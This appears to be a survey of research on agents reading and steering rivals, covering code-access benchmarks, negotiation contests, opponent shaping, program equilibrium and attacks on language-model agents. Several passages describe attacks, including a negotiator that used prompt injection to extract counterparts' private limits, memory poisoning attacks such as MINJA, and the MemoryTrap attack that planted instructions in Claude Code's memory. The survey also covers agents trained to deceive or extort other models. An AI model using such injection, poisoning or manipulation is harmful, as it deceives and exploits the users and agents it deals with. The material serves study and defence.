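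All five models won least often without code, more often with an imperfect reconstruction of the code, and most often with the true code.

The gain from reading code varied by model. GPT-5 benefited at first, but over the five rounds it learned to do almost as well from the results alone. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast hardly improved without code, so their advantage from reading it lasted. Rahmani and colleagues also found that each model gained most against the targets it did worst against without code. For true code, the correlation between a model's win rate without code and its gain ranged from −0.41 to −0.81.

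Part of that correlation comes from defining the gain as the win rate with code minus the win rate without it. An unluckily low score without code makes the gain look larger, and a challenger that already wins 90% of its games without code can't gain more than 10 points. The results over successive rounds are better evidence that weaker models benefit more, because the stronger models caught up without code and the weaker ones didn't.

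The test probably understates how much true code would help a determined attacker. The instructions with the code said that a well-designed program would do better than "a fragile exploit" and advised the challenger to write robust code first. A challenger that followed this advice would avoid tricks that work only against one exact program, such as the one that exploits FREQBOT2's tie-breaking rule. Such tricks are the main advantage of exact code over a good approximation.

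In other ways, the test favoured the reader. The targets never changed, so what the reader learned about them never went out of date, and no target could set a trap. For each game, the researchers chose the five targets that models had rebuilt most accurately, which makes rebuilt code look better than it would across all targets. The comparison between rebuilt and true code is also uneven in RoboCode, a game of tank combat, because the true code was in Java and the rebuilt code was in Python.

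The number of runs is unclear because the paper gives 540 in its main text and 720 in an appendix. At 150 games per run, 540 runs would match the stated total of about 81,000 games, but five models, three versions of the test, 20 targets and three repeats would make 900 runs. The overall ordering is the same for every model, so it is more reliable than the size of any one model's gain.

### Negotiators that drew out private instructions

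In a negotiation, an agent can learn its counterpart's limits by getting the counterpart to state them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which this happened. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The organisers scored how much value an agent won for itself, how much the two sides created together, how the counterpart rated the experience and how quickly they agreed.

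The agent that won the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means sending a model text that it mistakes for instructions. Its counterparts then revealed their bargaining positions and strategies. Whenever a counterpart proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent objected by asking how it was supposed to accept them.

The counterparts' ratings put this agent in the bottom 4% of the field, and it didn't win the competition because those ratings counted towards the final ranking. The overall winner reasoned at length before each negotiation about its own goals, its limits and what the other side might want, and it had safeguards to keep counterparts from seeing this preparation. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won for itself, the 99th for the value it created and the 97th for its counterparts' ratings.

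This is weaker evidence than a controlled test. The two agents differed in many ways besides what they knew about their counterparts, and nobody ran the first agent without the injection. Its questioning style may account for some of its success and some of its bad ratings. The winner's results also don't separate the effect of its safeguards from the effect of its preparation.

Drawing out private positions would have looked like a plain success if the competition hadn't counted the resulting bad ratings in the score. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so a dissatisfied counterpart couldn't refuse to deal with the agent again. In a market where agents meet repeatedly and remember each other, the tactic might hurt the agent more than it did here. The ratings do seem to reflect something people would notice, since agents' ratings were moderately correlated with humans' ratings (r = 0.54).

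Agents in the competition also had ways to win more value besides drawing out secrets. Those with more assertive instructions got better terms when they reached a deal. They also asked more direct questions, which Vaccaro and colleagues think may have helped them gather information.

### Why access and advantage come apart

In practice, reading a rival can hurt an agent even when the rival doesn't react, because the agent can ignore a misreading only if it recognizes the mistake. Suppose a model's program wins 60% of its games. Revising it based on a correct reading of the rival's code would raise this to 80%, while a revision based on a misreading would lower it to 50%. If the model reads the code correctly one time in three, it will average 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%, so it gains nothing. If it is right less often than that, reading the code lowers its average win rate.

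If the model instead tests each revision and keeps the old program whenever the new one is worse, it averages 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60%, or about 67%, without getting any better at reading its rival. Many models skip this step. In CodeClash's main tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 20%. These testing rates match the order of the changes in win rate only loosely, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested most often and still didn't gain. In RevengeBench's reconstruction task, every model sometimes replaced a good version with a worse one, which left the final version worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the targets, depending on the model.

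Access also helps an agent less if it can learn the same thing another way. In RevengeBench, GPT-5 could use its target's code but hardly needed the code after a few rounds of results. The weaker challengers needed the code more, and it helped them even though they were presumably worse at using it. The largest gains may therefore go to agents that can act on a reading but would struggle without it.

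The form of the reading also matters. Casper and colleagues' attackers received fresh activations at every step and had millions of steps to learn what they meant. The models in CodeClash received a long, already outdated program and had at most 30 steps to study it, revise their own code and test the result. Finding little benefit from source code under CodeClash's conditions is therefore weak evidence about how much live activations would help attackers like Casper and colleagues'.

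The clearest gains from reading a rival in these experiments came against football players, Go networks and game programs that stayed fixed while the reader prepared. Results were mixed in CodeClash, where rivals could read the reader in turn and rewrite themselves. None of these experiments varied only the rival's ability to respond, so the difference could have other causes.

Newer work has started to give agents their rivals' code without measuring how much it helps. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026) describes agents that develop attack and defence programs for robots over eight generations. Their feedback includes opponents' code from earlier tests, along with match histories, practice bouts and quality scores. The study doesn't separate the effects of these kinds of feedback, and it ran each set-up only once.

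Newer models have overtaken those tested in CodeClash and RevengeBench, and it isn't obvious whether reading a rival's code helps them more or less. They should make fewer mistakes when they study the code, but they should also play better without it, which leaves less to gain from access. To measure both effects, a test of current models would need to give the same model the code in some matches and withhold it in others, against rivals that can change their programs as well as rivals that can't.

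## Using knowledge of an agent's workings to steer it

An agent that understands how a rival makes decisions can steer the rival as well as predict its next move. It can choose inputs that lead the rival to a particular result, influence what the rival learns, or change the rival's stored data. Reading the rival's internal state helps with the first two, but an agent can often do both by observing only the rival's behaviour. Changing stored data requires a way to write to it, although the agent can sometimes get the rival to write the false data.

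### Choosing inputs to suit a known rule

Suppose a selling program opens at 100 and stores a secret price floor of 60 in its memory. Each time the buyer refuses, the program lowers its price by a quarter of the gap between that price and the floor. After n refusals, its price is 60 + 40 × (3/4)ⁿ. The buyer values the goods at more than 100 but loses 2 for each round of delay.

| Refusals | Price | Loss from delay | Total cost to the buyer |
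|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 0 | 100.00 |
| 1 | 90.00 | 2 | 92.00 |
| 2 | 82.50 | 4 | 86.50 |
| 3 | 76.88 | 6 | 82.88 |
| 4 | 72.66 | 8 | 80.66 |
| 5 | 69.49 | 10 | 79.49 |
| 6 | 67.12 | 12 | 79.12 |
| 7 | 65.34 | 14 | 79.34 |

A buyer who knows the rule should refuse six times and then accept a price of about 67. The sixth refusal lowers the price by 2.37, which is more than the delay costs, but a seventh would lower it by only 1.78. A buyer who knows the floor but not the rule might hold out for a price within 1 of the floor, which would take 13 refusals and cost about 87 in total, including the cost of delay.

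The buyer can also work out the rule without reading the seller's memory. The first three prices are 100, 90 and 82.50, so the second cut is three quarters of the first. If the cuts keep shrinking at that rate, they will add up to 10/(1 − 3/4) = 40, which puts the floor at 60. The best plan involves more than two refusals, so a buyer who spots the pattern does as well as one who knew it from the start. Reading the memory is worth more when delay is expensive. If each round cost the buyer 12, a buyer who had read the rule would accept 100 immediately, while one who refused once to see what happened would pay 12 to save 10.

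*TERMS-Bench* (2026) similarly instructs language models to infer a counterpart's hidden limit from its prices and language. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a user, warns that an agent can reveal its limit through its concessions without stating it.

A seller that knows what delay costs the buyer can use that knowledge too. If it commits to lowering its price by only 1.90 a round, the buyer never gains by waiting, and a buyer that can read the rule accepts a price of 100 at once. As in Chicken, the agent that has committed itself then benefits from being readable.

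Rules like the seller's also appear in commercial software. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a program that bargains with carriers for freight brokers and sets its offers by a fixed curve. In more than 100,000 simulated negotiations, it never took back an offer. A carrier that knew this could wait for a better price without fearing a worse one, though the broker might hire someone else first.

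Language models don't always benefit from knowing a rival's bargaining limit. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) sets up negotiations in which both sides, one side or neither knows the other's limit, and notes that, in theory, the informed side should have an advantage. But *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, citing work by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, reports that current models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

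Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar problem in negotiations over several issues at once. Agents that received their partner's preferences described them accurately and early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They made offers that suited the partner without consistently asking for something valuable in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. When the agents had to state what they wanted for each concession, single turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. A bargainer has to turn what it knows into a series of offers, which may be harder than choosing one good move.

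Unequal knowledge can also prevent agreement. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a moderate information gap between supplier and purchaser nearly eliminated agreements in one setting. A smaller gap slightly reduced the supplier's share of the gains in one setting and increased it in another, so the effect is hard to predict from the size of the gap.

An agent can also find effective inputs without seeing its target's internals, by practising against a fixed target. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a game where two agents exchange messages and then divide some coins. Each agent holds rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values the coins ten times as much. After about 50 training steps, the small model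 began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the large model, which was set to reason only briefly, accepted this.

### Threats aimed at a known limit

A threat is also an input chosen to produce a certain response. It works if the target believes it and expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. An agent that can read how much the target expects to lose by refusing therefore knows how much to demand.

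Suppose the threatened harm would cost the target H, and the threatener knows only that H is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Its best single demand is 50, which the target pays half the time, for an average gain of 25. If the threatener can read H in the target's files, it can demand slightly less than H every time and gain nearly 50 on average.

The difference is larger if carrying out a threat also harms the threatener. Suppose the threatener loses 20 each time it punishes a refusal. Without the reading, its best demand falls to 40 and its average gain to 16. With the reading, it still gains nearly 50 on average, because the target never refuses. The reading leaves the target worse off, even though the threatener never carries out a threat. The target loses nearly 50 on average, compared with 37.5 when a threatener who doesn't know H demands 50 and punishes every refusal.

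A reader may also learn which harm the target most wants to avoid. If an agent's notes show that one late delivery would lose it a major customer, threatening a delay is likely to work better than threatening a bad review. Reading the target's code can show that a threat would be pointless, for example because the target is programmed to refuse every demand whatever the harm.

In a repeated game, an agent can use a threat to earn more than its rival. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects in every third round and threatens to defect forever if its rival ever defects. With the payoffs used earlier, a rival that always cooperates averages (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 from permanent mutual defection. The agent averages (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33. Game theorists call this kind of strategy extortion.

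If the agent can read the lowest average payoff its rival will accept, it can work out how often to defect. Against a rival that will accept any average above 0, it can defect in nearly two thirds of the rounds and earn nearly 2.67 per round. Defecting that often against a rival that insists on at least 1 would lead to permanent mutual defection, and the agent would get 0.

### Shaping how a rival learns

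If a rival learns from experience, an agent can choose its own behaviour to influence what the rival learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for it called LOLA.

Let θ₁ be the parameters that determine the agent's strategy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let θ₂ be the rival's parameters. The agent's expected payoff, V₁, and the rival's, V₂, both depend on θ₁ and θ₂. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the rates at which a payoff changes as the agent's parameters change, and ∇₂ for the rates at which it changes as the rival's parameters change.

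A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and changes its parameters a little in the direction that raises its own payoff. If the rival learns this way, its next step is Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the rival has taken that step. When the step is small, this payoff is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁

where the raised T means that each change in the rival's parameters is multiplied by its effect on the agent's payoff and the results are added up. The rival learns from the agent's play, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues take the rate of change of this expression with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as constant. With δ as the size of the agent's own step, this gives the LOLA rule:

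Δθ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is naive learning. The second is large when the agent would benefit from a change in the rival and can affect the rival's incentive to make that change.

A simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability y, and the agent returns each act of cooperation in the next round with probability x. Then the agent's payoff is V₁ = 3y − xy and the rival's is V₂ = 3xy − y. At x = y = 0.5, the ordinary term pushes x down by 0.5, because returning cooperation is costly. The second term pushes x up by η × (3 − x) × 3 = 7.5η, which is 1.5 if η is 0.2. A naive agent therefore learns to return less cooperation, while a LOLA agent learns to return more. The rival learns to cooperate more only while x is above one third,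 so the LOLA agent benefits from keeping x above that level.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per step and mutual defection gives −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the rival's last move) in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for the naive learners.

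In a separate test, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Two naive learners playing each other earned −1.99 each, so shaping helped the naive learner too, though less than it helped the LOLA agent. Two LOLA agents did better, earning −1.04 each. Trying to shape the way a LOLA agent learns left both sides slightly worse off in this game than two LOLA agents.

An agent using LOLA needs to know its rival's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. If it can't read the parameters, it can estimate them by fitting a model to the rival's moves. Foerster and colleagues compared the two approaches in Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Agents that could read each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time,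 compared with about 60% for agents that used estimates. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

### Shaping with less access

Later researchers tried to make shaping work with less information and to look more than one learning step ahead. M-FOS, a method from 2022, treats the rival's whole course of learning as a game in its own right. It tries different behaviour and keeps whatever earns the most reward over many of the rival's updates, so it doesn't need the rival's learning rule. In simple games it still takes both players' strategies as input, but in Coin Game it receives only the board and both players' rewards.

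*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that LOLA's formula also applies to other kinds of internal state, as long as the rival updates them in a known, smooth way. The paper's method shapes a rival's beliefs instead of its parameters. A few numbers may be enough to describe those beliefs, whereas a neural network can have billions of parameters.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called DUOS to find its own learning rule. Once trained, it uses only its own payoffs and the moves it sees. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%.

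To check that DUOS had caused this by changing its behaviour over time, the researchers had it play its final strategy from the first match onward. The naive learner then cooperated only 14.1% of the time. Evidently, DUOS had led the learner in stages to cooperate and then taken advantage of it. By contrast, when two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

DUOS had the best average score of the methods that played all five games in the study, even though some of its competitors could read their rivals' strategies. An agent can therefore shape others effectively from their behaviour alone. But DUOS had trained against naive learners beforehand, and it didn't learn to shape its rivals in Coin Game.

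### Shaping language models

LOLA is impractical for large language models because its computing needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem with ShapeLLM, which gives a language model the last round's moves and a running count of earlier outcomes. This model, the shaper, played five 20-round games in a row against a second model, which updated its weights after each game. The shaper updated its own weights only after all five games, so its training rewarded it for the effect of its play on what the second model learned.

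When neither model was a shaper, both learned to defect and earned 1 a round. After training against a shaper, the second model earned 0.10, while the shaper earned 3.96. The second model could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so learning from experience left it worse off. The shaper received no information about the other model's weights. In a control test, giving one ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not produce this effect.

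Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for less. Two ordinary learners earned 1.30 each on average, because most pairs settled for hares. When one was a shaper, both earned about 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, limited to single-word moves, so larger models that can talk to each other may behave differently.

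A language model can adapt to a rival during a single conversation without changing its weights, and this can leave it open to shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a variety of fixed strategies. The agents learned to work out a rival's strategy during play and respond to it. This adaptation made them vulnerable, and a new agent that trained against one of them learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

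Agents that trained against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also came to cooperate. But when Weis and colleagues gave them the fixed rivals' parameters and told them which rivals were learners, they learned to defect against each other. The agents no longer had to work out a rival's strategy during play, so they had less reason to become adaptable, and other learners had less to gain from putting pressure on them. Access to a rival's internal state can therefore remove the conditions that lead agents to cooperate. The agents had this information throughout training, so the result doesn't show whether agents that already cooperate would stop if they gained it later.

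Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train language models that are harder to exploit. The method encourages an agent to help its partner when the agent has been doing well and discourages this when it has been doing badly, which leads to behaviour much like tit-for-tat. Training uses estimates of how each action affects the partner's payoffs, but the finished agent doesn't need them. A new agent trained against one of the finished agents learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it. However, two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

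### Writing to stored state

Changing an agent's inputs may affect only its current decision, but changing its stored data can keep affecting it after the attacker has left. Someone with direct write access may not need to understand the target in detail. Mind Bender didn't, but researchers had to learn what the Sokoban network's activations meant before they could change its plan.

Memory poisoning puts a false entry in a language-model agent's memory, which the agent may then treat as a fact, an instruction or an example to follow. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker may be able to poison the memory without opening the memory files. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that store exchanges with different users in one shared memory. The attacker's questions lead the agent to record a false connection, such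 as a claim that one patient's data is now under a second patient's number. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent may find that record and return the second patient's data.

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target led the agent to reason as the attacker intended. The second rate ranged from 57% with one medical database to 98.9% with one of the shopping agents. With the first medical database, it fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of other users' genuine questions in memory rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% with a second medical database and the shopping agent.

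Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that the original tests used idealised conditions. They found that the attack had a 62% success rate against GPT-4o-mini when the agent's memory was empty. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rate fell to about 7%. Having the agent retrieve ten records at a time instead of three raised it to 38%, the highest rate they found with genuine records present.

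Their own test used only two small models and a single pair of patients. Their agent also looked for records with similar spelling, while the agents in the original tests mostly compared meaning. Perhaps more importantly, the genuine questions that Dong and colleagues added to their tests never mentioned the target, so they didn't give the agent correct records to retrieve in place of the false ones. If that explains the gap, an attacker would find it harder to mislead an agent about a patient with a long history than about a new one.

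*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) similarly criticizes another attack, which works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times. A system that deletes duplicates would stop it. But *MemPoison* (2026) found that false memories shifted the answers of ten undefended agents towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents were right more than 90% of the time when nobody had tampered with their memory, so ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have revealed the weakness.

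*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving information more freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The jump from 7% to 38% when GPT-4o-mini retrieved more records is an example of this risk.

### MemoryTrap

In 2026, researchers at Cisco disclosed a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article by one of the researchers, calls it MemoryTrap. The attack starts when a user asks the agent to set up a downloaded project and approves installing a software package. Malicious code in the package then changes the agent's memory files and settings. At the time, Claude Code copied the beginning of the memory files into its system prompt, so it treated the planted text as trusted instructions in every project, even after the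 computer restarted.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start each reply with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked the agent where to store a secret access key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and didn't warn that this was dangerous.

The attackers needed to know how the product worked, including where it kept its memory and how much authority it gave to the contents, but they didn't need to read the user's existing notes. An operator who keeps an agent's notes private may therefore still be exposed if other programs can change them.

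Anthropic released a fix in version 2.1.50, which removed user memories from the system prompt. Planted text no longer has the same authority over the agent, but a program running under the user's account can still change the files. According to Cisco, Anthropic treats that account as fully trusted and considers users responsible for checking the software they install. According to OWASP's article, this is the right fix for this attack, but other tools may still trust their stored files too much.

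Poisoned memory can also spread between agents. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco says an agent that reads another's memory can take in whatever an attacker has put there. *MemPoison* found that false entries arriving through other agents or tools did more damage than those from users. An agent that reads a rival's notes to predict or steer it can therefore follow instructions that someone left in them.

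## Letting agents read each other in order to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, predicting a rival's move gives an agent no reason to cooperate unless that move depends on what the rival reads. Suppose two people each write a program to play a single round. Each program reads the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. If one person replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, the other program reads the new code and may defect too.

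The two people are playing a larger game, in which they choose programs instead of actions. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Let U(p, q) be the first player's payoff and V(p, q) the second's when the first submits program p and the second submits program q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U(p, q) ≥ U(p′, q) for every program p′ and V(p, q) ≥ V(p, q′) for every program q′.

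The idea is older than its name. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that it dates from about 1984 and that later papers reinvented it several times. He named McAfee as one of the people who wrote about it in the 1980s.

Letting programs read each other adds equilibria in which both cooperate, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the larger game. If the rival's program always defects, no program a player submits can change that, so the player does best to defect too.

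### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz's example program, which Duclaux and colleagues call CliqueBot, compares the rival's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it, and that player gets 0 if the new program defects or −1 if it cooperates. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot doesn't need to predict anything about its rival or understand the rival's code.

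This equilibrium breaks easily. If one player leaves an extra space in the code, the texts differ and both programs defect. The same happens if one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players can avoid this by agreeing on an exact text in advance, but that is hard when developers write long programs independently and at different times. Fixing a bug in only one copy also ends the cooperation.

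Matching programs can also support many different deals. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. Roughly, they can reach any outcome that gives each player at least what it would get if the other player punished it as harshly as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest punishment is defection, which limits the punished player's payoff to 0.

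Oesterheld gives the example of a deal in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first program averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the second averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The worse-off player still accepts, because any other program would get at most 0. The second program could even cooperate only one third of the time, which would leave the first with an average of exactly 0.

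Mutual reading makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine the terms. If each player submits a program that accepts only the 60% deal in that player's favour, the programs don't match and both players get 0. The players need a way to choose a deal beforehand, such as negotiation or a shared standard.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

A more robust program would respond to what its rival does rather than to how the rival's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed programs that try to prove statements about each other. Critch and colleagues study a version that limits the length of the proofs, which they call DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") and Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot.

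DupocBot receives its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

DupocBot finds a proof against a program that always cooperates if k is large enough, since the proof is fairly short. It defects against a program that always defects, because the statement is then false and the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

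Soundness also means that no rival can exploit DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates only when it has proved that its rival will cooperate, so the rival does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never gets −1 and its rival never gets 3.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it proves that the other will, which depends on what the other proves about it, and so on. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, giving them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the proof searches would run out and both programs would defect.

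A related program makes this less surprising. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my rival will cooperate". When it meets its own copy, that statement becomes "if this program cooperates, this program will cooperate", which is easy to prove.

DupocBot has to prove more than this. It must prove that its rival will cooperate, with no "if". A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this possible. For any statement P, if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. This condition is hard to meet for most statements, because a proof system can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable. But suppose P is "both DupocBots cooperate". If there is a short enough proof of P, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove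 P.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless circle with a statement that refers to itself. Let S be the statement "if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate". Ignoring the limit on proof length, the rest of the argument has four steps.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that a proof of S exists. Together with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
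2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly the statement S, so these steps are a proof of S.
4. Since there is a proof of S, step 1 gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find it, and they do.

Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem still holds when programs search only proofs up to a given length, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs don't need the same limit.

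Two DupocBots are therefore in program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and neither can get more by switching programs, because the only higher payoff is 3 and no program gets that against DupocBot. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot cooperates with programs that differ from it in spacing, wording or even programming language, as long as it can prove that they will cooperate.

The programs can cooperate without proof that the other is certain to do so. Critch and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof that its rival cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two such programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or 90% if q is 0.95.

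### Proofs that lead to defection

CupodBot, described earlier, reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its rival will defect. When k is large, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default and never exploits a rival. The argument is the same as above, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there is a proof that both defect, both find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

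Oesterheld points out that actions are only labels to these programs. A program that plays A whenever it can prove its rival plays A will play A against its copy, whether A is good or bad for the players. The designer therefore has to make the program look for a proof of the outcome the designer wants.

Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions. Suppose two companies cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well, and each would defect if it became confident that the other was about to. If they open their records to each other, the expectation of defection may become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that an organisation should adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other side will, and do so before it becomes more transparent. Inspection records and a signed statement that both sides will cooperate might then be enough to start cooperation without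 a contract to enforce it. This is an analogy, since companies don't search for formal proofs and their policies are more open to interpretation than code.

The table shows what the two programs do when their proof searches are long enough.

| Match | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect | 0, 0 |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | 3, −1 |
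| Either program and one that always cooperates | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Either program and one that always defects | Both defect | 0, 0 |

In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they meet, and in 2026 Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture using symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa.

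Making the exchange in both programs at once doesn't change which proof searches succeed, so it reverses both moves. The new match is also the old one with the players' seats exchanged, so CupodBot must play the opposite of whatever DupocBot plays. Since no rival can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

Critch and colleagues had considered this kind of argument but saw a gap in it, because swapping the actions in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically, and in that system the result holds for every limit k.

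They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper. One of the paper's programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my rival will defect". Critch and colleagues set this program's match against one that always cooperates as an easy exercise, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. But an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the statement it is searching for. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore defects against everyone when its search is long enough.

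If specialists can get an easy example wrong, a designer shouldn't rely on intuition to predict how such programs will interact. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The roughly 159,000 lines took about two months, and language-model agents wrote most of them. A small team can therefore do this kind of checking, at least for simple programs.

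### The difficulty of finding proofs

DupocBot's search is far too slow to run as written. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 50 characters. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the match results by proving theorems about the programs instead of running the searches.

Critch and colleagues reply that a program can search in a better order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. But a prepared proof works only with rivals similar enough to the one its author had in mind. Better search methods could handle more varied rivals, but they would take longer.

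A rival's cooperation may also be hard to prove. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its rival will, so it may defect against a program that was going to cooperate but has tangled code. Duclaux and colleagues give the subtler example of a program that cooperates because its own search, also limited to k characters, finds nothing. DupocBot then has to prove that this search fails, and such a proof may be longer than k characters. Whether it is depends on an open question in logic.

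DupocBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot can exploit such programs because it cooperates only if it can prove that its rival will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs, but whether two copies of it cooperate depends on the same open question.

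### Simulation with a chance of stopping

An agent can avoid proofs by running its rival's program and copying the result. This works if only one player does it. The rival then does best by cooperating, because its own move will be copied. If both players do it, the programs get stuck in the endless loop described earlier.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem by adding a small random chance of stopping. With probability e, his program cooperates without looking at its rival. Otherwise it simulates how the rival would play against it and copies that move. He compares this to tit-for-tat, with the outright cooperation corresponding to the first round.

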